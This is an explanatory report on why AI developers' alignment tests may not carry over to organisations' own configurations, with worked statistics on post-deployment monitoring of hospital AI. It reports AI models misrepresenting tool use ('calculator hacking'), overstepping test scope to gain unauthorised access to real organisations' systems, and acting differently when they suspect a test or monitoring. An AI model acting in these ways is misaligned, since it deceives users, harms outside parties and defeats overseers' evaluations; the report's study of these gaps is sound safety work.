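The researchers chose the training data and the questions to look for this effect, so 20% is not an estimate for a company that trains a model on ordinary emails. But that company should still repeat a broad set of alignment tests, including some on subjects that the training never touched. If it trained a model to write payroll code, for example, and then checked only the payroll code, it would miss a change like this one.

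### Tools and approval steps

Some misbehaviour is possible only with a particular tool. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's models used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Evaluators who tested the model without a browser would have found no cases.

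Internet access makes a model's actions considerably more consequential. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. There was no comparison group without internet access, so this rate does not measure the effect of the connection. The incident does show that the consequences of a model's actions can depend heavily on two settings that an administrator could change in a minute.

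A new tool can also make a system worse at its job. In the clinic simulation, Opus 5 agents that could send each other messages succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for those that could communicate only through shared patient notes and the calendar. Messaging raised GPT-5.6-terra's success rate by about 3 percentage points. A clinic would probably expect messaging to help whichever model it used.

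Removing an approval step lets more of a model's mistakes through, as when users bypass permission prompts in a coding agent. It can also change what information an agent has when it acts. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' simulations, AI assistants placed an order or booking for a group in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but in a third to a half of them, the message had not reached the model by the time it checked out.

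The researchers reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 teams kept the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% in a plain rerun without it. Sonnet 5 teams kept it 62.3% of the time, compared with 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. Before removing an approval step, an organisation should find out whether the step also makes the agent read something it would otherwise miss.

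### Teams of agents

Organisations increasingly split a job among several copies of a model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided up the work and eight coders each wrote a part. All the agents in a team used the same model and worked towards the same goals.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so they had to treat at least 27 to reach 95%. Even if everyone they treated had sepsis, the cost would be 27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, or an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore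 had to choose between the two goals.

In a second task, they built software to recommend 50 news articles. Its goals of limiting misinformation and attracting views also conflicted. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

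| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task (59 points) and the smallest on the news task (3 points). A hospital that had tested it only on the news task would have had no warning of the gap on sepsis.

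Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

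That explanation is less certain than the gap. The researchers assigned set-ups at random, but they only observed how the agents behaved within each one. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour from transcripts. It had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. Earlier work had also found a gap on both tasks, so the gap on a typical task may be smaller. The study treats the single agent's choice as the aligned one, which most hospitals would accept, but the instructions didn't rank the two goals, so a team that missed sepsis patients to save money was still following one of its instructions.

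Asking agents to review each other's work, even with an explicit focus on safety, didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was having the project manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the software. On the sepsis task, this raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 84 points, putting it above the single agent's score.

Agents can also end up sharing work when no one designed them as a team. If ten managers each give a personal assistant access to the same budget, the company has a group of agents with different goals and no one in charge. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios covering a clinic, group orders, a software release and researchers who shared a computing budget. When each researcher had their own Opus 5 agent, the group achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when one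 agent served everyone. Many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

### The argument against transfer

Results like these support a simple argument against relying on a developer's alignment tests:

1. A test shows how a model behaves under the configuration in the test.
2. Organisations run the model under other configurations.
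3. The model's behaviour depends on its configuration.
4. Therefore, the test doesn't show how the model behaves in an organisation.

A test of the original system can't prove how the changed system will behave, but it may still be useful evidence, because behaviour can depend on configuration a little or a lot. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the capabilities of the most advanced models depend on context, prompting, tools and surrounding systems. That is surely right, but an organisation needs to know how much its own changes matter.

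In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, the choice of model accounted for 24% of the variation in safety scores on the news task, and the set-up, meaning how the company had organised the agents, accounted for another 6%. On the sepsis task, the model accounted for 5% and the set-up for 16%. Knowing the model would therefore have helped more in forecasting the safety of the news software, while knowing the set-up would have helped more for the sepsis software. Both comparisons cover only Anthropic models, which may resemble each other more than models from different developers do.

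Some traits persist across many conditions, at least within one kind of work. In the 25 scenarios with a shared computing budget, Opus 5 agents never shut down or shrank another researcher's job without consent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. This looks like a stable difference in character, because the jobs, budget and number of agents varied across the scenarios. Yet when Opus 5 agents shared a group order or booking, 72% of runs included at least one edit that went against the special request. The two measures aren't equivalent, but a company that inferred from the first result that Opus 5 agents respect other users' wishes would have been wrong about shared orders and bookings.

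### Forecasts from replayed conversations

A developer can try to measure transfer directly by forecasting how often a model will misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model counted the bad replies in each of 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about a tool, to forecast how often each kind would occur. After the new model's release, they compared these forecasts with the actual rates.

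Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 1,000, a forecast could be several times too high or too low without lowering the correlation much. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it had a smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

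That simple assumption worked well because many rates barely changed from one model to the next, which is evidence of persistence. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. Changes in what people asked therefore caused smaller forecast errors than changes in the software around the model, which organisations alter most often.

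The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, so it provides little evidence about how a model behaves with a company's own prompt and tools. But a company can apply the same method by running its own past conversations through its planned configuration before staff start using it. It would need to keep the documents and tool results from each conversation as well as the text.

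Tools make replay harder, because a model with access to a real payment tool might send payments during the test. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. That fell to 11.6% when the imitating model lacked this information.

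A company with no past conversations could start from public ones. Forecasts based on replies to public conversations with older models from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. After pausing internal use of a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI also built tests from that model's real failures. It found that improving on those tests made the model's behaviour in use safer. So test results can carry over to real use when the tests resemble the work, and the lack of a guarantee is not a reason to ignore them.

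### What a clean test result guarantees

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent trials of its payroll assistant in one configuration and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is `p`, the chance of 1,000 trials without a failure is `(1 − p)^1000`. The 95% upper bound is the value of `p` that makes this chance 5%:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%`

An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate may not be low enough, because at 10,000 payroll tasks a month, that rate would mean 30 failures. The bound is also higher if the trials aren't independent. If the company ran 100 different tasks ten times each and the model always responded to a repeated task in the same way, it effectively has only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

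Now suppose a quarter of the assistant's use happens in configurations that nobody has tested, perhaps because one department has added a tool and another has removed the clerk's approval. The trials say nothing about that quarter, so the guaranteed bound has to allow for failure every time:

`0.75 × 0.3% + 0.25 × 100% = 25.2%`

Without further information, the tests can rule out only failure rates above a quarter for payroll tasks. That figure is an upper bound, not a prediction, and even modest further information lowers it sharply.

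| What the company knows about the untested quarter | Upper bound for all use |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 25.2% |
| Failures are at most 21 times as common as the bound for tested use | 1.8% |
| No failures in 300 independent trials of that quarter | 0.5% |
| The software makes this kind of failure impossible there | 0.2% |

The figure of 21 comes from the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 and is only an illustration, since a company's changes could easily have a larger effect. The row for 300 trials combines two separate 95% bounds, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The last row requires a technical limit, such as an account that can't make payments. Telling the model not to make them isn't enough.

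Testing a random sample of real use is more efficient. If the company draws its 1,000 trials at random from everything the assistant does, about 250 will come from the configurations it would otherwise have missed. If none of the trials fail, the 0.3% bound applies to all use, without assuming anything about how the configurations compare. The sample has to come from records of actual use, because a list of approved configurations would leave out the workarounds.

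The overall figure can still hide a dangerous configuration that is rarely used. A configuration that accounts for 1% of use would get only about ten of the 1,000 trials, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. If that configuration can change bank details, the company should test it separately, with many more trials.

A large organisation may have hundreds of configurations and be able to test only some of them thoroughly. If it tests 20 at random and finds no serious problems, up to 14% of all its configurations could still have one, at 95% confidence (`1 − 0.05^(1/20)`). It would do better to test every configuration that has powerful tools and a random sample of the rest. The results apply only to the configurations as tested, so one that gets a new tool or prompt counts as untested again.

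### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently in an organisation than it did in the developer's tests because it recognised that it was being tested. This difference can look identical to one caused by the organisation's changes.

AI models can often recognise tests easily. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

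AISI studied models that developers had not yet released and concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes performed differently when they were being monitored.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat and added one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, but the difference for Fable 5.2 is large.

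Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The sentence in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark and described it as measuring behaviour, so the two results are compatible.

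Other evidence points the other way. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that a situation was fake. The model then talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. Anthropic also reported that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed signs that suspicion of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse. An organisation therefore can't correct a published result by shifting it a few points in a known direction.

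A model can also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

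Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A company could create the same mismatch by copying a prompt from its test system into a live one without removing a line about dummy data.

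An organisation can separate the effects of test awareness from those of its own changes by running the same tasks on the system before and after the changes, each time with and without obvious signs of a test.

| | Obvious signs of a test | No obvious signs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer's configuration | 1% | 5% |
| Organisation's configuration | 3% | 7% |

The developer published a failure rate of 1%, and the organisation sees 7% in use. The organisation's new prompt and tools account for only 2 of the 6 percentage points of difference. The other 4 appear in the developer's own configuration once the signs of a test are removed. Undoing every local change would therefore lower the rate to 5%, not to the 1% the organisation might expect if it blamed its changes for the whole difference.

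The comparison works only if the tasks in both columns are equally difficult, so the evaluator should change names, formatting and file labels but not the work itself. Removing every sign that a task is a test is difficult, but an evaluator can come close. Souly and colleagues built a simulated AI laboratory that the models they tested couldn't reliably tell from real use. A company could remove most of the signs by building its tests from its own past tasks.

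## Choosing checks that show the gap after deployment

An organisation can retest a changed system only if it knows that something has changed. It finds out through post-deployment checks, which measure a system, its users or its results after real use begins. The table matches nine checks to four kinds of workaround and lists the checks in roughly the order an organisation would start them. The silent run comes before real use but provides a baseline for the other checks.

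| Check | Changed settings | Unread alerts or approvals | Altered inputs | Unapproved chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Estimates their effect | No | No | No |
| Inventory of live configurations | Yes | No | No | Only on the organisation's equipment |
| Usage and override logs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Planted cases | No | Yes | No | No |
| Expert review of samples | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
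| Direct observation | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Staggered or randomised introduction | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only | No, and they can distort the comparison |
| Incident reports | After a visible failure | After a visible failure | Rarely | After a visible failure |
| Outcome tracking | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only | Effect only |

"Effect only" means that the check can show a change in results but not which workaround caused it, or whether any did.

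### Silent runs and inventories

According to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, a silent run can test whether data arrive in time, whether the software is reliable and how many alerts staff would get. The hospital can also replay the stored scores to estimate the effect of its own muting rule, but it can't learn from a silent run how staff will respond to alerts. The main drawbacks are that a silent run takes up an analyst's time and adds a delay of some months. After a software update, the hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one.

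An inventory lists every place where the system is running, with its version, threshold, muting rule and recipients. For a language model, it lists the prompt, tools and permissions instead. IT staff can export the settings each night and compare them with the approved ones. If the hospital approved a threshold of 25 for 14 wards and two of them are using 40, somebody will know the next morning, whereas outcome data might take months to show a difference. The inventory takes little work once it is automatic, but it doesn't show how people habitually use the system.

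Checks should also cover the incoming data. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months. The fault was found only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. A daily count of missing, late and implausible values might have caught it much sooner.

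### Usage logs and the number of alerts needed

Logs cover every case and take little work to collect if the software already keeps them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking alert volume, override rates and response times, among other things. Response times can reveal more than override rates. For example, a nurse who closes alerts for 12 patients in 40 seconds at the end of a shift probably hasn't examined those patients. IT staff can produce the figures, but someone who knows the ward has to interpret them. Logs also don't record work done outside the software.

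A fall in the acknowledgement rate may be chance if there are few alerts. Suppose staff acknowledged 60% of alerts last quarter, and the hospital wants to be able to detect a fall to 50%. The number of alerts it needs in each period is:

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²`

Here `p₁` and `p₂` are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 alerts in each period. A department with 29 alerts a day, like the busiest of the Ohio emergency departments, would collect that many in two weeks. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,530 alerts in each period.

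The formula treats the alerts as independent, but one nurse's responses tend to be similar. If each nurse gets 20 alerts and the correlation between a nurse's responses is 0.1, the hospital has to multiply the required number of alerts by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. It would then need about 1,117 alerts in each period, which would take more than five weeks to collect.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A hospital that makes 12 independent monthly comparisons at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (`1 − 0.95^12`). A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better suited to continuous monitoring. It keeps a running total of how far each week's rate falls below the expected rate, and signals when the total passes a limit. Several slightly low weeks in a row can trigger it even if none would stand out alone.

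### Testing and watching staff

Planted cases are the most direct test of attention, as the planted-command study showed for coding agents. A hospital would need clinicians to write the cases and would have to release staff from the ward to answer them. If 40 nurses each spent half an hour on five cases, the hospital would get 200 responses from 20 hours of nursing time, not counting preparation. Because the nurses would be away from the ward, the test wouldn't show how they behave at four in the morning with eight patients.

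Expert review uses real decisions, but it is slow. At 15 minutes a chart, a clinician would need 100 hours to review 200 overridden and 200 accepted alerts. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose adding "autoraters", language models that grade another model's answers against a written standard. An organisation could have the autorater grade everything while experts check a random sample of its grades. Neither the autorater nor the experts would detect a caseworker's inflated assessment if the rest of the file supported it.

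Direct observation can catch workarounds that look normal in every record, such as scanning a copy of a patient's wristband. It works much better for frequent workarounds than for rare ones. If nurses use a workaround in one of every 50 drug administrations, an observer who watches 150 has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they use it in one of every 1,000, the chance is only 14%. Both figures assume that nurses behave as usual when watched, which is more likely if the observer isn't their manager.

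Getting permission for this kind of study can also be slow. A practitioner quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from full ethics review.

### Introducing the system in stages

In the morning-and-afternoon comparison of child-welfare screening, the county had no reliable records from before it began using the score. A hospital with 12 wards could avoid that problem by recording the time to antibiotics on all of them for three months, then switching the alert on in three randomly chosen wards each month. It could then compare each ward's times before and after the alert, and compare wards with and without the alert in the same month, which removes the effect of a bad flu season.

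Staggering the launch across wards measures the alert as staff use it, workarounds included. It costs little more than an ordinary launch, since few hospitals could train every ward at once anyway, but a statistician has to plan it beforehand. The estimate will be imprecise with only 12 wards, and nurses who move between wards take their habits with them. Once the last ward has started, no comparison group remains to show whether the effect fades. The hospital can use the same method later to test a new muting rule or prompt.

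A formal trial gives stronger evidence. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend trials that randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to use a model or not. They acknowledge that such trials can take years, by which time the model may need recalibrating and testing again.

### Incident reports and compliance records

Anyone can file an incident report, and reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. But people have to notice the failure and be willing to report it. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that users are likely to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

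Incident counts also need a denominator. If one ward reports 12 incidents in 6,000 alerts and another reports 4 in 500, the second ward's rate is four times as high, at 8 per 1,000 alerts compared with 2. Even this comparison is misleading if staff in the first ward are afraid to report incidents.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake in self-driving cars. California required companies testing such cars to report disengagements, when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. People have used these reports to rank companies, although the companies chose different roads and conditions, and the state says it did not design the reports for comparison. National crash reports have similar problems, because several reports can describe the same crash and the totals don't account for miles driven.

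One study did better by comparing 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with benchmarks for human drivers. But only Waymo had the detailed mileage data, and it had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues accept company involvement in such work because outsiders often lack the data to do it, but they ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

They identify five ways an accurate record can fail to support a comparison. Each raises a question about a hospital that requires nurses to acknowledge every alert and records that they acknowledge 98% of them.

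| Mismatch | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Construct | Does clicking "acknowledge" mean that the nurse examined the patient? |
| Exposure | How many alerts did each ward get, and about how many patients? |
| Domain | Did the wards have similar patients and staffing? |
| Capture | Does the log include alerts that staff muted or never opened? |
| Governance | Who chose the definitions, and can anyone outside the ward check the data? |

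Lin and colleagues propose writing down the answers in an "evaluation contract" before drawing any conclusion. The evaluator starts with the claim, such as "the alert leads to faster treatment", and works out what data would support it. Their position paper presents no new data, so it doesn't show that such contracts prevent mistakes. The advice is still sound, because a hospital that starts with whatever its software logs will probably end up measuring clicks.

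*CIRCLE* describes a fuller procedure for turning a worry into a measurement. The name stands for its six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. In its example, school leaders worry that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot.

1. **Contextualize.** Evaluators ask staff and families what concerns them and define "over-reliance" as deferring to the chatbot instead of using one's own judgement.
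2. **Identify.** They design classroom scenarios in which over-reliance would be visible.
3. **Represent.** Teachers from different schools try the system, and evaluators also recruit people who don't use AI.
4. **Compare.** Evaluators count how often teachers review the quizzes the chatbot writes, and compare the results with automated tests of the same scenarios.
5. **Learn.** They discuss the findings with the schools in plain language.
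6. **Extend.** The schools continue to monitor use, from the whole district down to individual pupils and teachers.

The fourth stage makes it possible to measure a workaround such as a teacher handing out quizzes without reading them, which skips the human step the school was counting on. *CIRCLE* concedes that this work is slower and costs more than automated testing, and that it may be beyond many teams acting alone. Its school example is an illustration, so it provides no evidence that the six stages lead to better decisions than a simpler survey and a few classroom visits.

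### When a successful alert looks inaccurate

Outcome tracking follows what happens to patients or clients. It takes little extra work if the organisation already records the outcome, and it measures what the system is supposed to improve. But staff who respond to an alert can prevent the event it predicted, which changes the data used to judge the alert.

Suppose a silent run produces 1,000 alerts, of which 145 precede sepsis, for a positive predictive value of 14.5%. The model misses another 89 cases, making 234 in total. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and staff treat infections early enough to prevent 60 of the 145 cases. Only 85 alerts now precede sepsis, and the measured positive predictive value falls to 8.5%. The third column gives the figures if staff later stop acting on the alerts.

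| | Silent run | Staff act on alerts | Staff stop acting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 145 | 85 | 145 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 49% | 62% |
| All sepsis cases | 234 | 174 | 234 |

The alerts prevented a quarter of all sepsis cases until staff began ignoring them. A manager who watched only the accuracy figures would think that the model had deteriorated when the alerts went live and recovered when staff began ignoring them. Measured accuracy can therefore improve because of a workaround that harms patients.

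Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure never falls. They point out that models paired with the most successful treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy. Good accuracy in a silent run doesn't guarantee a benefit either. As *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains, the number of true alerts is only an upper limit on the number of outcomes the alert could prevent. In the invented hospital that limit is 145, and the number actually prevented depends on the treatment and on what staff do.

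### When a harmful prediction looks accurate

A prediction can also come true because people act on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with the better outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

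Take a hypothetical example with 100 patients for each type of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, the first figure stays at 60 and the second drops to 20, so 20 more patients die within six months. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

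Computer scientists call these cases performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the thing it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means benefit or harm, for a simple model that uses one yes-or-no characteristic and replaces a policy of treating everyone or no one. If nobody got treatment before and the hospital now treats those at high risk of a bad outcome, a falling AUC means that the model helped. If everybody got treatment before and the hospital now withholds it from those at low risk, a falling AUC means harm. A hospital therefore needs a record of its earlier practice to interpret the change. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one, so these rules may not hold for them.

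The paper also proves that, in the same simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed ones. If using the model leads patients with a predicted risk of 30% to get an effective treatment, fewer than 30% of them should have the bad outcome. If 30% still do, using the model hasn't changed their results.

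### Separating the model's accuracy from its effect

Hospitals can avoid this problem by introducing the system in stages and scoring patients silently on the wards still waiting, where treatment prompted by the alert can't affect the results. If the positive predictive value stays at 14.5% on the waiting wards but falls to 8.5% on the live ones, early treatment probably explains the drop. If it falls on both, the model has probably got worse or the patients have changed. Comparing total sepsis cases and deaths on the two sets of wards shows whether patients benefit.

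After the last ward has started, the hospital can monitor a step that precedes the outcome, such as the time from an alert to the first antibiotic. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If accuracy falls while clinicians follow nearly all of them, the system may be succeeding by preventing the outcomes it predicts. Prevention is an unlikely explanation for the fall if clinicians follow few of them.

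Measuring accuracy only among patients who got no early treatment may be simpler, but most of them have low scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this approach can still work if the hospital compares predicted and actual results at each level of risk, and the paper develops a CUSUM chart for doing so. One of two conditions must also hold. Either treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same results without treatment, or any bias in who gets treated stays constant over time. The second condition fails if staff gradually come to trust the model more or grow tired of it, and a hospital worried about workarounds expects such changes.

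A more ambitious approach is to build a model that predicts what would happen with and without a given treatment, such as antibiotics. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. Ideally, the model is built on data from randomised trials. If it is built on ordinary records, it depends on the hospital having recorded every important reason for giving the treatment.

Retraining on records from after launch can make things worse. The 60 patients in whom staff prevented sepsis would appear in those records as never having been in danger, so the new model would learn to give similar patients lower scores and might stop warning about them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed medical AI, cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for such feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

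*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) suggests deciding first what the monitoring is for. One aim is to detect when a model's performance no longer matches its original validation. Another is to minimize patients' exposure to a faulty model. A hospital with the second aim may reasonably accept more false alarms to find a fault sooner.

### What developers and organisations can see

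With language models, the developer and the adopting organisation usually each hold part of the information needed to judge a workaround. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers track changes in performance and system stability, while adopting organisations examine the system's safety in their own work.

| | Developer | Organisation using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can often see | Patterns across many users, model versions, the model's internal workings | The task, the case file, what staff did with the answer, the result |
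| Often can't see | Local procedures, checks outside its software, whether the answer helped | Other customers' failures, internal changes to the model, staff's personal accounts |
| Privacy limits | Promises to business customers, laws on personal data | Confidentiality of patients and clients, employees' privacy |

Suppose a model leaves an allergy out of one discharge letter in 10,000. A hospital that writes 2,000 letters a month would see this about once every five months and might blame the doctor who signed the letter. A developer whose customers write 10 million letters a month would have about 1,000 such letters a month. But the developer probably couldn't recognise them, because the allergies are in patient records that it never received.

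Even when developers can analyse conversations, they may not know what the user intended. Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying usage that Rao and colleagues mention, can't definitively determine the purpose of a request. Reporting only broad patterns protects users but hides details that could explain a failure. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations also left out business accounts.

The organisation, by contrast, can look up the patient's record and ask the doctor what happened, but sending the conversation to the developer may break the law or a promise of confidentiality. Removing names is not always enough, because times and details of an activity can identify someone. Staff also have a claim to privacy, and heavy monitoring may push them towards their own phones, where the surveys of shadow use suggest some of the work already happens.

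An outside auditor may see less than either of them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that researchers and civil-society groups can usually only submit inputs and examine outputs, while trusted auditors and regulators may get documents or partial access.

The hospital and the developer could avoid much of the difficulty by exchanging counts instead of conversations. The hospital could report that 7 of 12,000 letters left out an allergy, along with the dates and the model version. In return, the developer could announce every change to the model and say whether other customers had reported the same fault. A count of one might still identify a patient at a small clinic, so the clinic would have to combine its figures with those of other clinics before sharing them.

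### The NIST report and what hospitals monitor

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts monitoring into six categories. It concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The institute held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

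| Category | What it measures | A barrier or gap that practitioners or researchers named |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers to compare outputs with |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across several systems |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each influences the other |
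| Security | Weakness to attacks and misuse | Models that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Complicated and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No agreed measures of benefit |

Most workarounds belong under human factors. That category took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, and practitioners named a wider range of problems in it than in the others. Rao and colleagues suggest it may be relatively underexplored. Cost, a shortage of qualified staff, competitive pressure and the lack of trusted standards were among the barriers that affected every category. The report collects opinions and doesn't measure how common each barrier is or which checks work. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists how often to monitor as one of the open questions.

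*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introduction, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% didn't know. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives 58.1% from the same survey, which doesn't conflict with the 79% because it counts only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

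The breakdown by hospital type appears to use the stricter measure. The figure is 62% for hospitals in a larger system and 38% for independent ones, which were also much less likely to use predictive AI at all. About half of the invited hospitals took part, and the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't.

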